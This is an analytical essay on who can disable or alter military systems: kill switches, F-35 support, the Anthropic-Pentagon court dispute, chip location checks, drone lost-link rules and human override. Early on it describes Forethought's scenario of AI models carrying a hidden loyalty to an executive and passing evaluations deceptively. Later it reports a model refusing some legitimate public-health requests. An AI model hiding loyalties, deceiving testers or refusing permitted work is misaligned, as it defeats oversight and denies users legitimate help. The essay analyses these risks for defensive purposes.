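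In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the research organisation Forethought is more concerned about insiders, especially the heads of companies that develop the most advanced AI. It describes a scenario in which a chief executive replaces most of his staff with obedient AI systems and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Each generation passes the loyalty to its successor. Years later, the armed forces buy weapons that one of these generations designed, and the weapons obey the executive instead of their commanders.

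In this scenario, careful vetting at the time of purchase may come too late, because the models that built the weapon were already disloyal and could have worked hard to pass the army's tests. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to examine the training data, the training code and its full history, as well as the finished model.

Forethought says the scenario depends on AI much more advanced than the systems of April 2025. It accepts that the deception researchers had trained into models at the time was basic and easy to discover, and that an insider would have struggled to add a secret loyalty to a major model without colleagues noticing. It expects this to change if AI systems take over most of the development work, because fewer people would be in a position to notice. AI has advanced quickly since April 2025, so these statements about what models could not do may already be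 out of date. But neither Forethought nor IAPS reports a secret loyalty in a deployed system.

Both recommend buying from several independent suppliers, which would help against basic backdoors as well. Suppose that each supplier's model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden loyalty. An army with one supplier has a 10 per cent chance of depending on a disloyal model. If it uses three models and acts only when at least two agree, the chance that disloyal models form the majority is:

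3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 per cent

The chance that at least one of the three models is disloyal rises to about 27 per cent, but a single disloyal model cannot decide the outcome. Running three models costs more, and comparing their outputs takes longer, which may matter when a missile is a few seconds away.

The calculation is also valid only if the models fail independently, which may not be true even if the companies are separate. Suppliers who train on the same public text may all collect the same poisoned documents. Forethought warns that if one developer gets far ahead, its AI may design most military systems, which would then share the same weaknesses. It also expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers. An army that wants independent models will therefore have to consider what data and tools each supplier used, as well as the number of suppliers.

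## Disputes over suppliers who could disable or alter military systems

An army that cannot fully inspect a chip or a model has to trust the company that made it, and several governments have argued publicly about whether they can trust their suppliers. These disputes are useful evidence because officials and companies describe arrangements they would normally keep private, sometimes under oath. But each side also wants to win the argument, and an accusation that a supplier has a hidden way to disable or alter a system often turns out to be a complaint about ordinary dependence on that supplier.

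### Zittrain's proposal for exported weapons

In June 2014 the insurgent group Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and enough American-supplied equipment for three army divisions, including tanks, helicopters and anti-aircraft guns. It used these weapons to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces, and the United States began bombing equipment it had supplied. Jonathan Zittrain, who directed Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, responded with an article in Scientific American. *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* proposed that exporters consider building in a way to disable heavy weapons remotely, as Apple had done with the iPhone.

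In one version, a weapon would stop working after a set date unless it had received a coded renewal signal from a satellite. The owner would send renewals routinely and stop if someone stole the weapon. In Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, Zittrain said that a hacker could at worst keep a weapon working past its date, because there would be no stop command to forge.

This works well against seizing but poorly against blocking. If an enemy jams the renewals, the rightful owner's weapons will stop working when their time runs out. If a tank tries to renew once a day and jamming defeats 80 per cent of attempts, the chance that it fails n days running is 0.8ⁿ, which is 21 per cent for a seven-day limit and about 0.1 per cent for a 30-day limit. The longer limit is much safer for the owner, but it gives a thief up to 30 days of use. Islamic State took the dam about two months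 after Mosul, so even a 30-day limit would have expired by then if Iraq had stopped the renewals promptly. The calculation treats each day as independent, which would be wrong for a besieged garrison under constant jamming.

Zittrain himself worried that a switch might fail when its owner needed it, and worried more that it might be triggered against the owner's wishes, for example by an enemy who had hacked it. Tank crews start their vehicles without a key because soldiers lose keys in battle. He also accepted that physical possession of a device is often "game over", so a lock can at most delay a thief. Governments that trusted the switch might also export more weapons, which would leave everyone worse off if thieves then learned to bypass it.

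Zittrain thought the buyer was the simplest choice to hold the switch. If the exporting government held it, the weapon would become "a service rather than a product", and he expected many buyers to choose other suppliers. He also imagined giving the switch to the United Nations Security Council, where a veto would usually prevent its use.

Schneier summarised the proposal without endorsing it in *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), and most commenters were hostile. One predicted that an enemy would eventually forge the disabling signal, through a programming mistake, a bribe or a break-in at the contractor, and that surviving troops would then disconnect the switch from their own weapons. Another pointed out that a missile may sit in a bunker for 20 years with its power off, so it has no running clock to trigger an expiry date.

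The same reader criticized a related idea Zittrain had mentioned, using satellite navigation to make anti-aircraft missiles work only in Syria. Jammers for these signals are cheap. If the missile won't fire without a signal, the Syrian government can disable it with a jammer, but if it fires anyway, a terrorist with a jammer can use it at an airport in New Jersey. These comments are anonymous and prove nothing about any real weapon, but the argument is sound. The designers of the drones' abort command faced the same choice.

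### The F-35 and the kill switch that nobody found

In March 2025 the United States paused military aid to Ukraine, and European newspapers began asking whether the US government could also switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. According to The Aviationist's *The F-35 'Kill Switch'* (2025), more than 1,100 of these aircraft were in service with 16 armed forces. Portugal and Canada said they were reconsidering which fighters to buy.

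Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* reports that the F-35 programme office replied, "There is no kill switch." Belgian and Swiss officials also denied that one existed. A seller's denial is weak evidence by itself, and buyers would struggle to check it because the aircraft runs about eight million lines of code and American policy forbids foreign operators to conduct independent tests outside the continental United States. Only Israel may run a fully independent system for its aircraft.

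But the people who suspected a switch had no evidence for one either, and the United States has a reason not to want one. If American and exported F-35s had the same hidden receiver, an enemy who discovered the command could ground both fleets. The United States can also put great pressure on a buyer without a switch. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Breaking Defense that losing access to American maintenance, spare parts and computer networks would "quickly" hobble a buyer's aircraft.

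How quickly a loss of support would affect an F-35 fleet depends on which kind of support stops. The logistics network, ALIS, tracks the condition of each aircraft, helps crews plan missions and gets spare parts to the right place. The Pentagon is replacing it with ODIN. Neither system connects to the controls that fly the aircraft, so losing the network would not bring down a jet or stop one from taking off, but it would make maintenance much more complicated.

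A shortage of parts would ground aircraft gradually. Suppose that a country has 40 F-35s and that each has a 2 per cent chance per week of breaking a part that only the United States can supply. After T weeks the expected number still flying is:

40 × 0.98ᵀ

This gives about 24 aircraft after six months and 14 after a year. The rate is invented. Mechanics could slow the decline by taking parts from grounded aircraft, while a war would speed it up because the aircraft would fly more often and suffer damage.

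The mission data file could become a problem sooner. It describes the radars and other targets that the aircraft may meet, so that its computer can identify them from sensor data. The aircraft also uses the file to plot the route where enemy radar is least likely to detect it. Bill Sweetman, an aviation writer quoted in The Aviationist, calls the file an "electronic battle manual" and says that it needs rapid and frequent updates during a conflict. A 90-person team at a US air force base prepares these updates for Australia, Canada and Britain. Italy had produced a first file for its own fleet by December 2022, so some allies can do at least part of this work.

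An old file might work well for months in peacetime, but in a war an enemy could change how its radars transmit and make parts of the file useless in a day. A rival who knew that Washington had cut off an ally could wait until the updates stopped before making that change. Withholding general software upgrades would take the longest to do damage. The aircraft would still fly and fight, but it would fall further behind new air defences each year. Neither Pettyjohn nor The Aviationist gives a measured timescale for these effects.

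In early 2026 the Dutch defence secretary said that he could "jailbreak" the F-35, meaning make it accept software from someone other than its manufacturer. *Jailbreaking the F-35 Fighter Jet* (Schneier, 2026) reports the remark without technical detail, so it is better evidence of Dutch frustration than of Dutch capability. Even a successful jailbreak would not supply spare parts or up-to-date knowledge of Russian radars. It could also make the aircraft less secure. If Dutch engineers replaced the manufacturer's key with their own, the aircraft would still reject unauthorised software, but if they switched off the check, an enemy with access to a maintenance computer could load any software.

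Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the British institute RUSI, thinks the argument focuses on the wrong dependence, because an air force that also relies on the United States for targeting, long-range communications and munitions could not fight for long without American help, whatever aircraft it flew.

### The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The F-35 dispute took place mostly in newspapers, but a dispute over AI models went to court, which forced both sides to be more exact about what the supplier could do. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, and later a special version called Claude Gov. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive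 cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Defense Department) asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. The department said it had no interest in either use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. It objected to a company holding a veto over lawful military operations.

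Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to agree. When it refused, he ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created with foreign sabotage in mind. He made the designation formal on March 3 under two laws.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage terms.

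If Michael's account is right, the phone call would have been a slow and fragile control path. An enemy could have delayed an operation by cutting off the executive's phone, or timed an attack for hours when nobody would answer. But the need to call would have constrained only officers who chose to respect the contract, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its terms on military systems and could not see how the department used the model.

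### Shutdown, updates and training

Government lawyers told the court in March that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or alter the technology's behaviour before or during operations if it felt its red lines were being crossed. The evidence for the technical claims in this statement varies greatly.

The evidence that Anthropic could shut Claude down remotely is very weak. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner*, filed in April 2026, states that once Claude runs in the department's classified systems, the company has "no technical means to disable, alter, or influence it". Anthropic hands over a finished model, and the weights do not change by themselves. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot interfere with the model.

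The government soon retreated on this point. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude around a military operation. A week later his second declaration discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the department's lawyers were telling the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". Anthropic's account comes largely from its head of public sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, and outsiders cannot inspect a classified network to check it. But the department did not contradict him, although it could inspect the network and had a strong motive to do so.

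Anthropic cannot stop the model, but the contractors and cloud companies that run the servers can presumably switch them off, and so can anyone who breaks into those companies' systems.

A harmful update is more plausible. Michael's memo warned of a "black box" that could contain backdoors, and the government later argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model, not by issuing small patches as with ordinary software. Cloud providers and the department test the new model before it replaces the old one. The California court noted that the government never explained why these tests would be inadequate.

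Such tests can miss a hidden trigger, as the laboratory experiments showed. The government could have made this point, but it applies to any supplier's model and so gives no reason to single out Anthropic. The department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. It could also refuse a new version it distrusted and keep using the old one, though it would then fall behind. A buyer of the F-35 who declined American software would face a similar choice.

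Nobody disputes that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in training. All developers do this with their models, partly by teaching them to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice. A refusal that is only a nuisance to an analyst could matter a great deal during an attack.

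Trained refusals differ from a backdoor because the supplier admits to them and a customer can look for them by asking. They are still hard to predict in borderline cases. During arguments in a second case in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested forgetting about "the kill switch in real time" and raised a remaining concern: "The model is unpredictable." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), which quotes him, adds that other companies' models are opaque too. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might well announce new red lines.

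Anthropic's best argument about its own motives is that a real saboteur would have quietly signed the contract. The department's conduct is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. It planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and the day after the designation Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. But the argument applies only to Anthropic's leaders. It does not rule out sabotage by a dishonest employee, or by a foreign intelligence service that broke into the company and altered a model before delivery.

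### Two courts and two definitions

The courts reached opposite results, largely because the two laws define the risk differently. The law in the California case, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function to, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that open disagreement about contract terms did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had skipped required steps, including a discussion of less drastic measures. She set the designation aside.

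The other law, Section 4713, refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse tasks as manipulating its design, and did not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but they held that the definition depends on what a supplier does. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighboring words such as "sabotage" and thought it covered only deceptive or subversive acts.

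The majority's reading has some merit as a description of technical risk, because a general whose software blocks an order has the same problem whatever the supplier intended. But it is extremely broad as a legal test. National Law Review points out that it could cover any company that can send software updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. Almost every supplier of a modern command system would qualify, so the label would no longer help distinguish dangerous suppliers from normal ones.

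*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that after the government abandoned its claim about deployed models, the court relied on Anthropic's role in training and on updates the company could "in theory" send. Neither court found a hidden mechanism in Claude.

The Pentagon may continue removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

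### Models that stay on the supplier's side

Soon after the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI said the arrangement was cloud-only and that it would run its own safety software. Whether a model is delivered to the customer or run as a cloud service matters more for security than the wording of either contract. A supplier's influence over a delivered model ends when the customer installs it, whereas a cloud supplier remains in the control path during the operation because each request passes through equipment it helps to run.

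Leaving the supplier in control of the model has advantages. A supplier who can see misuse may be able to stop it. The supplier can also correct a dangerous fault for every user within hours, while an army that holds its own copy has to test and install a replacement first. The supplier can also keep the model off drones, which limits its use in autonomous weapons.

However, this arrangement also gives the supplier the kind of control that the Pentagon had accused Anthropic of having. A company that runs safety software in the cloud could tighten its rules in the middle of an operation. A faulty filter could also reject urgent requests by accident, and an enemy who cut the link to the data centre would deprive the army of the model altogether. According to a leaked memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". His opinion deserves some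 caution because he was a competitor who had just lost the customer. If he was right, the filter would prevent little misuse, but an intruder could still try to exploit it.

The customer can reduce these risks by keeping a tested copy of the model on its own servers, ready to take over if the service stops. The supplier could then no longer enforce its restrictions, which is presumably one reason for a supplier to insist on cloud hosting.

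### Backdoor suspicions about exported chips

An American supplier has also come under suspicion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the chip maker Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor or kill switch, and argued that building one in would help hackers. The regulator did not publish technical evidence for its suspicion.

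China's worry arose from the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The bill would require a way to check the location of advanced chips after export. Its supporters wanted to catch smugglers who send chips to buyers barred by export rules.

A location check does not need a satellite receiver. A trusted computer can send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

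greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away along the cable. A smuggler cannot speed up the reply, and slowing it down only makes the chip look further away. He could still cheat by extracting the key and answering from another machine near the trusted computer.

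A check of this kind reports only the chip's location and cannot stop the chip, so the strongest objection to a kill switch does not apply. But whoever collects the answers gradually builds a list of where advanced chips are, which a foreign intelligence service would value if it revealed a military data centre. If the chip also needed a valid check to keep working, the mechanism would become a version of Zittrain's renewal signal, and an enemy could disable the chip by blocking the check.

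China could investigate more easily than a foreign buyer of the F-35 because its engineers could buy H20 chips and take them apart. But as with the ProASIC3, finding a suspicious circuit might not have settled the dispute. A government that distrusts the seller can also remain suspicious after an inspection finds nothing, and the American debate about adding controls gives it a reason to do so.

### What an intruder at the supplier inherits

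Anthropic, Nvidia and the F-35 programme office all answered accusations about their own intentions. But an adversary who breaks into a supplier's network, recruits one of its engineers or steals a key can do whatever the supplier could do. The supplier's actual access therefore matters more than its promises.

| Arrangement | Access the supplier keeps | What an intruder at the supplier could do |
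|---|---|---|
| Weapon that needs renewals | Sends or withholds them | Keep stolen weapons working, or let an ally's weapons expire |
| F-35 support | Prepares software and mission data | Learn which radars the aircraft can identify, or corrupt the data |
| Model on the customer's servers | Trains and delivers new versions | Plant a trigger in the next version |
| Model in the supplier's cloud | Takes part in every request | Read requests, change answers or stop the service during an operation |
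| Chip with a location check | Learns where the chip is | Find military data centres |

The cloud arrangement leaves the army most exposed, because an intruder could act whenever they chose. With a delivered model, the intruder would have to alter a version before the customer tested it, then wait for someone to install it. They could not change their plan afterwards, but any trigger they had hidden in the model might remain as long as the army used that version.

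A government can also gain a supplier's access legally. Zittrain observed that vendors increasingly control products after selling them and that governments can "command those vendors". Congress had this danger in mind when it passed the law that the Pentagon later used against Anthropic. Anthropic notes in its brief that Congress had already banned federal agencies from using software from the Russian company Kaspersky, because it was concerned that the Russian government could "capitalize on access" that the products gave. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service went further and bought a supplier, Crypto AG.

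The number of suppliers matters as well. The Army's NGC2 system had more than 60 by August 2026. If each had a 1 per cent chance of suffering a serious break-in during a year, and the break-ins were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45 per cent

Most break-ins would not reach a weapon, because the supplier of a map display, for example, may have no way to affect anything else. Although a system is safer with three models that can check one another, adding 60 suppliers who can each alter it makes it less safe. An owner who wants the benefit of many suppliers therefore has to limit which parts of the system each one can affect.

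The owner of a military system can also require two signatures on every update, one from the supplier and one from the owner's staff. If an intruder has a 1 per cent chance of stealing each key, and the two thefts are independent, the chance of stealing both is 1 in 10,000. But an intruder who alters the update before the supplier signs it may not need the second key, because the owner's staff may sign the update too. To prevent this, the staff would have to find the alteration, which they often cannot do in a trained model.

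## Operating experience of speed, reliability and human override

Requiring a second signature makes an update safer but slower to install. There is a similar trade-off in combat when a person has to check what a weapon is about to do. A control path therefore has drawbacks even if no enemy gets into it. The weapon loses time while it waits, it may do the wrong thing when the link breaks, and someone may stop it by mistake. Leaving out the control path avoids these problems, but then nobody can correct the weapon once it is on its way.

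### Waiting for a veto

A designer can make a weapon report its target and then wait for a fixed time, called a veto window, in which an operator may object. If a drone flies at 30 metres a second and the window lasts 20 seconds, the distance it covers before it may attack is:

30 × 20 = 600 metres

A lorry driving at 15 metres a second covers 300 metres in 20 seconds, which may be enough to reach a wood or a crowded street. An opponent who knows the length of the window knows how long he has to move or start jamming.

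The effect of jamming depends on whether the designers let the system attack without a reply from the operator. If they do, a jammer cannot prevent the attack, but he can prevent the operator from cancelling a mistaken one. If the system needs the operator's approval, jamming protects the target. Most opponents would prefer that the system need approval, because they mainly want to survive.

When a system proceeds unless an operator vetoes the action, the operator can improve the chance of stopping it by repeating the veto. If he sends it once a second and jamming blocks a share q of the attempts, the chance that every attempt in a 20-second window fails is q²⁰. This is about one in a million if jamming blocks half the attempts, 12 per cent if it blocks 90 per cent, and 36 per cent if it blocks 95 per cent. A longer window makes the veto more reliable because it allows more attempts, but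 it also gives the target more time to escape.

A 20-second veto window is too long for some defences. A ship that detects a missile 24 kilometres away has 80 seconds before impact if the missile flies at 300 metres a second, and the window takes up a quarter of that time. If the missile flies three times as fast, the ship has about 27 seconds, and the window leaves fewer than 7 in which to shoot.

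Weaker authentication would save very little of this time, nearly all of which is for a person to look at the screen and think. A computer can check a digital signature in a small fraction of a second, and a radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach a ground station through a satellite in geosynchronous orbit.

Operators also stop attacks that they should have allowed. In a hypothetical case, a force proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 10 are mistaken, and its operators veto 90 per cent of the mistaken attacks and 2 per cent of the correct ones. They prevent 9 mistakes and cancel about 20 correct attacks, so the veto is worth having if a mistaken attack is more than about twice as bad as a missed target. An enemy can worsen this ratio without access to the link by making real targets look civilian.

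### What a drone does when it loses its link

Control links fail even without an attack. Kallenborn writes in *Swords and Shields* that Russia's Uran-9, an unmanned ground combat vehicle, performed poorly in Syria, partly because its remote-control range was much shorter than expected. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what an unmanned vehicle will do when it loses contact with its operator. This lost-link rule is part of the control path because anyone who can jam the link can trigger the rule.

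A drone whose control link is jammed may return to its base, land where it is, or continue its mission. As with the abort command, jamming stops the attack if the drone returns and prevents a recall if it continues. An observer may also find the base by following a returning drone, and an enemy who captures a landed drone can study its receiver.

A rival might exploit the way a drone automatically responds to losing its control links. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone, that looked largely intact. Iranian officials said their forces had brought it down electronically. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that the forces had jammed the drone's links, which made it fall back on its autopilot, and had then sent it false satellite navigation signals so that it landed in Iran. American officials said the drone's operators had lost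 control of it and blamed a malfunction.

Neither government published technical evidence that outsiders could check. The drone's condition does not settle what happened, since an aircraft might come down fairly gently under its own autopilot after a fault. The American military navigation signal is encrypted and hard to forge, which counts against the engineer's account unless the drone could fall back on the open civilian signal. The method he described is at least coherent, because it uses jamming to trigger the lost-link rule and then deceives the equipment that rule depends on. Whatever happened in 2011, designers should assume that rivals have thought of this method.

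Recent weapons can often keep operating after they lose contact with their operators. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone that appeared in February 2025. It can operate where jamming blocks radio control, and reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets by itself. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators chose the targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could likewise keep chasing a target that an operator had selected.

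A drone that continues towards a target chosen by a person can still hit it at the wrong moment, such as after civilians have arrived. A drone that also looks for new targets can make a much wider range of mistakes, but it is harder to stop by jamming, which explains the appeal of such weapons in Ukraine, where both sides jam heavily.

Outsiders cannot always tell which rule a weapon follows when it loses contact with its operators. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking without a data link to their operators, and some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this. A rival is equally uncertain until it captures a drone or watches enough of them under jamming, so the owner gains some advantage by keeping the rule secret and changing it between missions.

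### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented case for stronger human control comes from the American Patriot air defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the U.S. Army, Patriot batteries shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and a British Tornado, killing three aircrew. Fox News dates these incidents to March and April. The pilot of an American F-16 also fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one, but nobody was hurt.

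The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a short summary of its classified report. It often had too little data to establish exact causes, but found several general failings. Mode IV, the system for recognising friendly aircraft, had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises. Air defence units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". The batteries also ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained their operators to trust the software.

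Mode IV resembles a built-in access mechanism. The battery sends a coded question, and the right answer from an aircraft is in effect an instruction not to shoot. The two crews needed this protection, but an enemy who could forge the answer would get it too, so the designers could not simply make the system accept weaker replies.

The automatic protocol was meant for heavy missile attacks. In about 30 days of fighting, however, the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. Under these conditions, a very small error rate was enough to kill people. The batteries engaged two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties. These were, however, two of only 11 engagements in total, or 18 per cent, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports and describes as unacceptable.

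The Defense Science Board recommended changes to the software, displays and training to give operators more control. This is good evidence that the Army had automated more than the war required, because an average of one missile every three days does not overwhelm a crew. It is weaker evidence that a human check would have saved the two aircraft. The operators would have seen the same false identification on the same screens, and an override is of limited use to someone with no independent reason to use it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills operators needed to track aircraft had declined because training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

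Automation also had a strong record at its main job, stopping missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and the missiles caused no damage or loss of life. A slower protocol might have let a missile through. Nobody has published an estimate of that risk, so the Patriot record shows the harm from too little control in one war but not how much control would have been best.

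### How the damage grows before anyone can intervene

An autonomous weapon operating in error does more harm the longer it takes someone to stop it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) uses "damage potential" to mean the harm such a weapon could do before someone corrects it. Damage potential depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is, how long correction takes, how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach.

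If a launcher with 16 missiles fires one at the wrong target every 10 seconds, an operator who stops it after 20 seconds has let it fire 2. An operator who needs two minutes has let it fire 12, and if nobody can stop it, it fires all 16. If 50 launchers run the same faulty software and meet the same conditions, the totals become 100, 600 and 800 missiles. Scharre argues that militaries have to consider all the identical weapons in use at one time, because a flaw or an opening for hackers in one is likely to be in the rest.

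As a real example of such a shared fault, he cites eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testers had not noticed how the software would respond to the line, although its location was well known. No enemy caused the failure, but one who knew of the fault could have planned to exploit it.

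The type of human control mainly affects how long a failure goes uncorrected. Scharre distinguishes weapons that wait for approval before each attack, weapons that a person supervises and can halt, and weapons that nobody can correct until the task is over. He also warns that supervision may help little at high speed. A passenger who can grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic has only "the illusion of control", especially if he was not watching the road. The operator will often learn of a failure only after the first mistake, and can then only limit the damage.

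Human override also depends on how the operator reaches the weapon. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that Patriot crews had physical access to their system and could disable it after a mistake. A remote software kill switch works only if the link survives and the weapon still obeys commands, which a hacked weapon may not. A separate circuit that cuts power to the trigger would still work after an intruder had altered the main software. If a crew member has to operate that circuit by hand at the weapon, a distant enemy cannot seize control of it. A manual cutoff of this kind suits an air defence battery or a ship but not a drone 50 kilometres away.

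Autonomy may also make hacking more rewarding. To take over a remotely piloted drone, an enemy has to reproduce the pilot's controls and keep flying it. Defense One argues that with an autonomous drone, the enemy only has to change its general instructions, and the drone will carry them out.

Scharre's argument is based on reasoning rather than measurement. He wrote that autonomous weapons generally did not yet exist, and he assumed that such a weapon would work properly under most conditions. His conclusion that slow correction allows more damage hardly needs proof, but the public record does not show how often such weapons fail in combat.

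### Claims about speed in the Iran war

Commanders who want less delay have mostly offered their own statements as evidence. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said AI tools let his commanders decide "faster than the enemy can react" and shortened processes from hours or days to seconds, according to Arab News. He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

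Cooper was in a good position to know, but he was also defending his own campaign. He did not name the systems or say whether the processes that took seconds included approving strikes or only tasks such as sorting satellite images. No independent measurement of the time saved seems to be public. The earlier report of 2,000 targets in 96 hours measures output, as does the claim that Israeli analysts who once produced about 50 targets a year could produce 100 a day with AI. Neither figure gives the time spent on each target or the share of targets that were correct.

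If the claim is roughly true, it changes which step is slowest. Suppose a strike once took six hours of analysis and ten minutes of human approval. If AI cuts the analysis to ten seconds, the total falls from 370 minutes to just over 10, and approval accounts for about 98 per cent of it. The human check takes as long as before, but it now looks like the only obstacle. Removing it would save only ten more minutes, while the force has already saved about six hours with the check in place.

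Ten minutes can matter when the target is a mobile launcher. The revised American targeting doctrine of April 2026 states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", as Bloomberg reported. It also predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing. Both statements are forecasts, and the doctrine also states that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems.

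The most notorious strike of the war, an American attack on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, killed at least 168 people, most of them children, according to Arab News. The United States has not disclosed whether AI was involved. Without a record of how the school came to be a target and how long anyone spent checking it, the case cannot show whether more time would have prevented the attack.

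Officials also want to approve equipment faster. On September 28, 2026, the defence secretary signed a memorandum on weapons for shooting down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the secretary later issued a corrected version. Counting delay as a risk is sensible, because an undefended base may lose people while it waits for approval. But if officials have to justify every refusal and no approval, they have an incentive to approve. Refusing would be particularly hard for security reviewers who suspect that a system has a built-in access mechanism but cannot yet prove it.

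### What the rules require

The main American rule is still the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A weapon that cannot keep to its commander's intended time and area must either end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing. Designers must give trained operators clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. Under a separate principle for military AI, the department must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

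The directive defines failure to include enemy jamming, false signals, cyber attacks and infiltration of the supply chain, as well as ordinary faults. It requires designers to protect the weapon against tampering in proportion to the harm an unauthorised person could do with it. It also requires officials to keep watching for changes that call for new tests of whether the weapon can "resist interference by unauthorized parties".

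None of this requires a permanent radio link. A weapon with no link could satisfy the rule on engagements by stopping when its time ran out or when it reached the edge of its area. The directive also allows weapons that no operator supervises. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt if they shoot only at equipment, such as missiles, and not at people. This exemption is reasonable because such defences have the least time to react and often have a crew nearby.

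Before officials approve a weapon for use, its developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. An army needs this ability if it discovers a flaw during a war. But the reprogramming channel would also give an intruder a new way to change the behaviour of every weapon it reaches, so the directive's rules on tampering have to protect that channel at least as well as the weapon.

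Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, including the security risks, and thought that it changed little from the 2012 version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered a further revision within 90 days and also calls for a review every year. The deadline was September 3, 2026, but no updated text appears to have become public by mid-November. Annual reviews would help the rules keep pace with the technology, but they would also give rivals a yearly account of how American weapons are supposed to stop, unless the department kept the details out of the public version.

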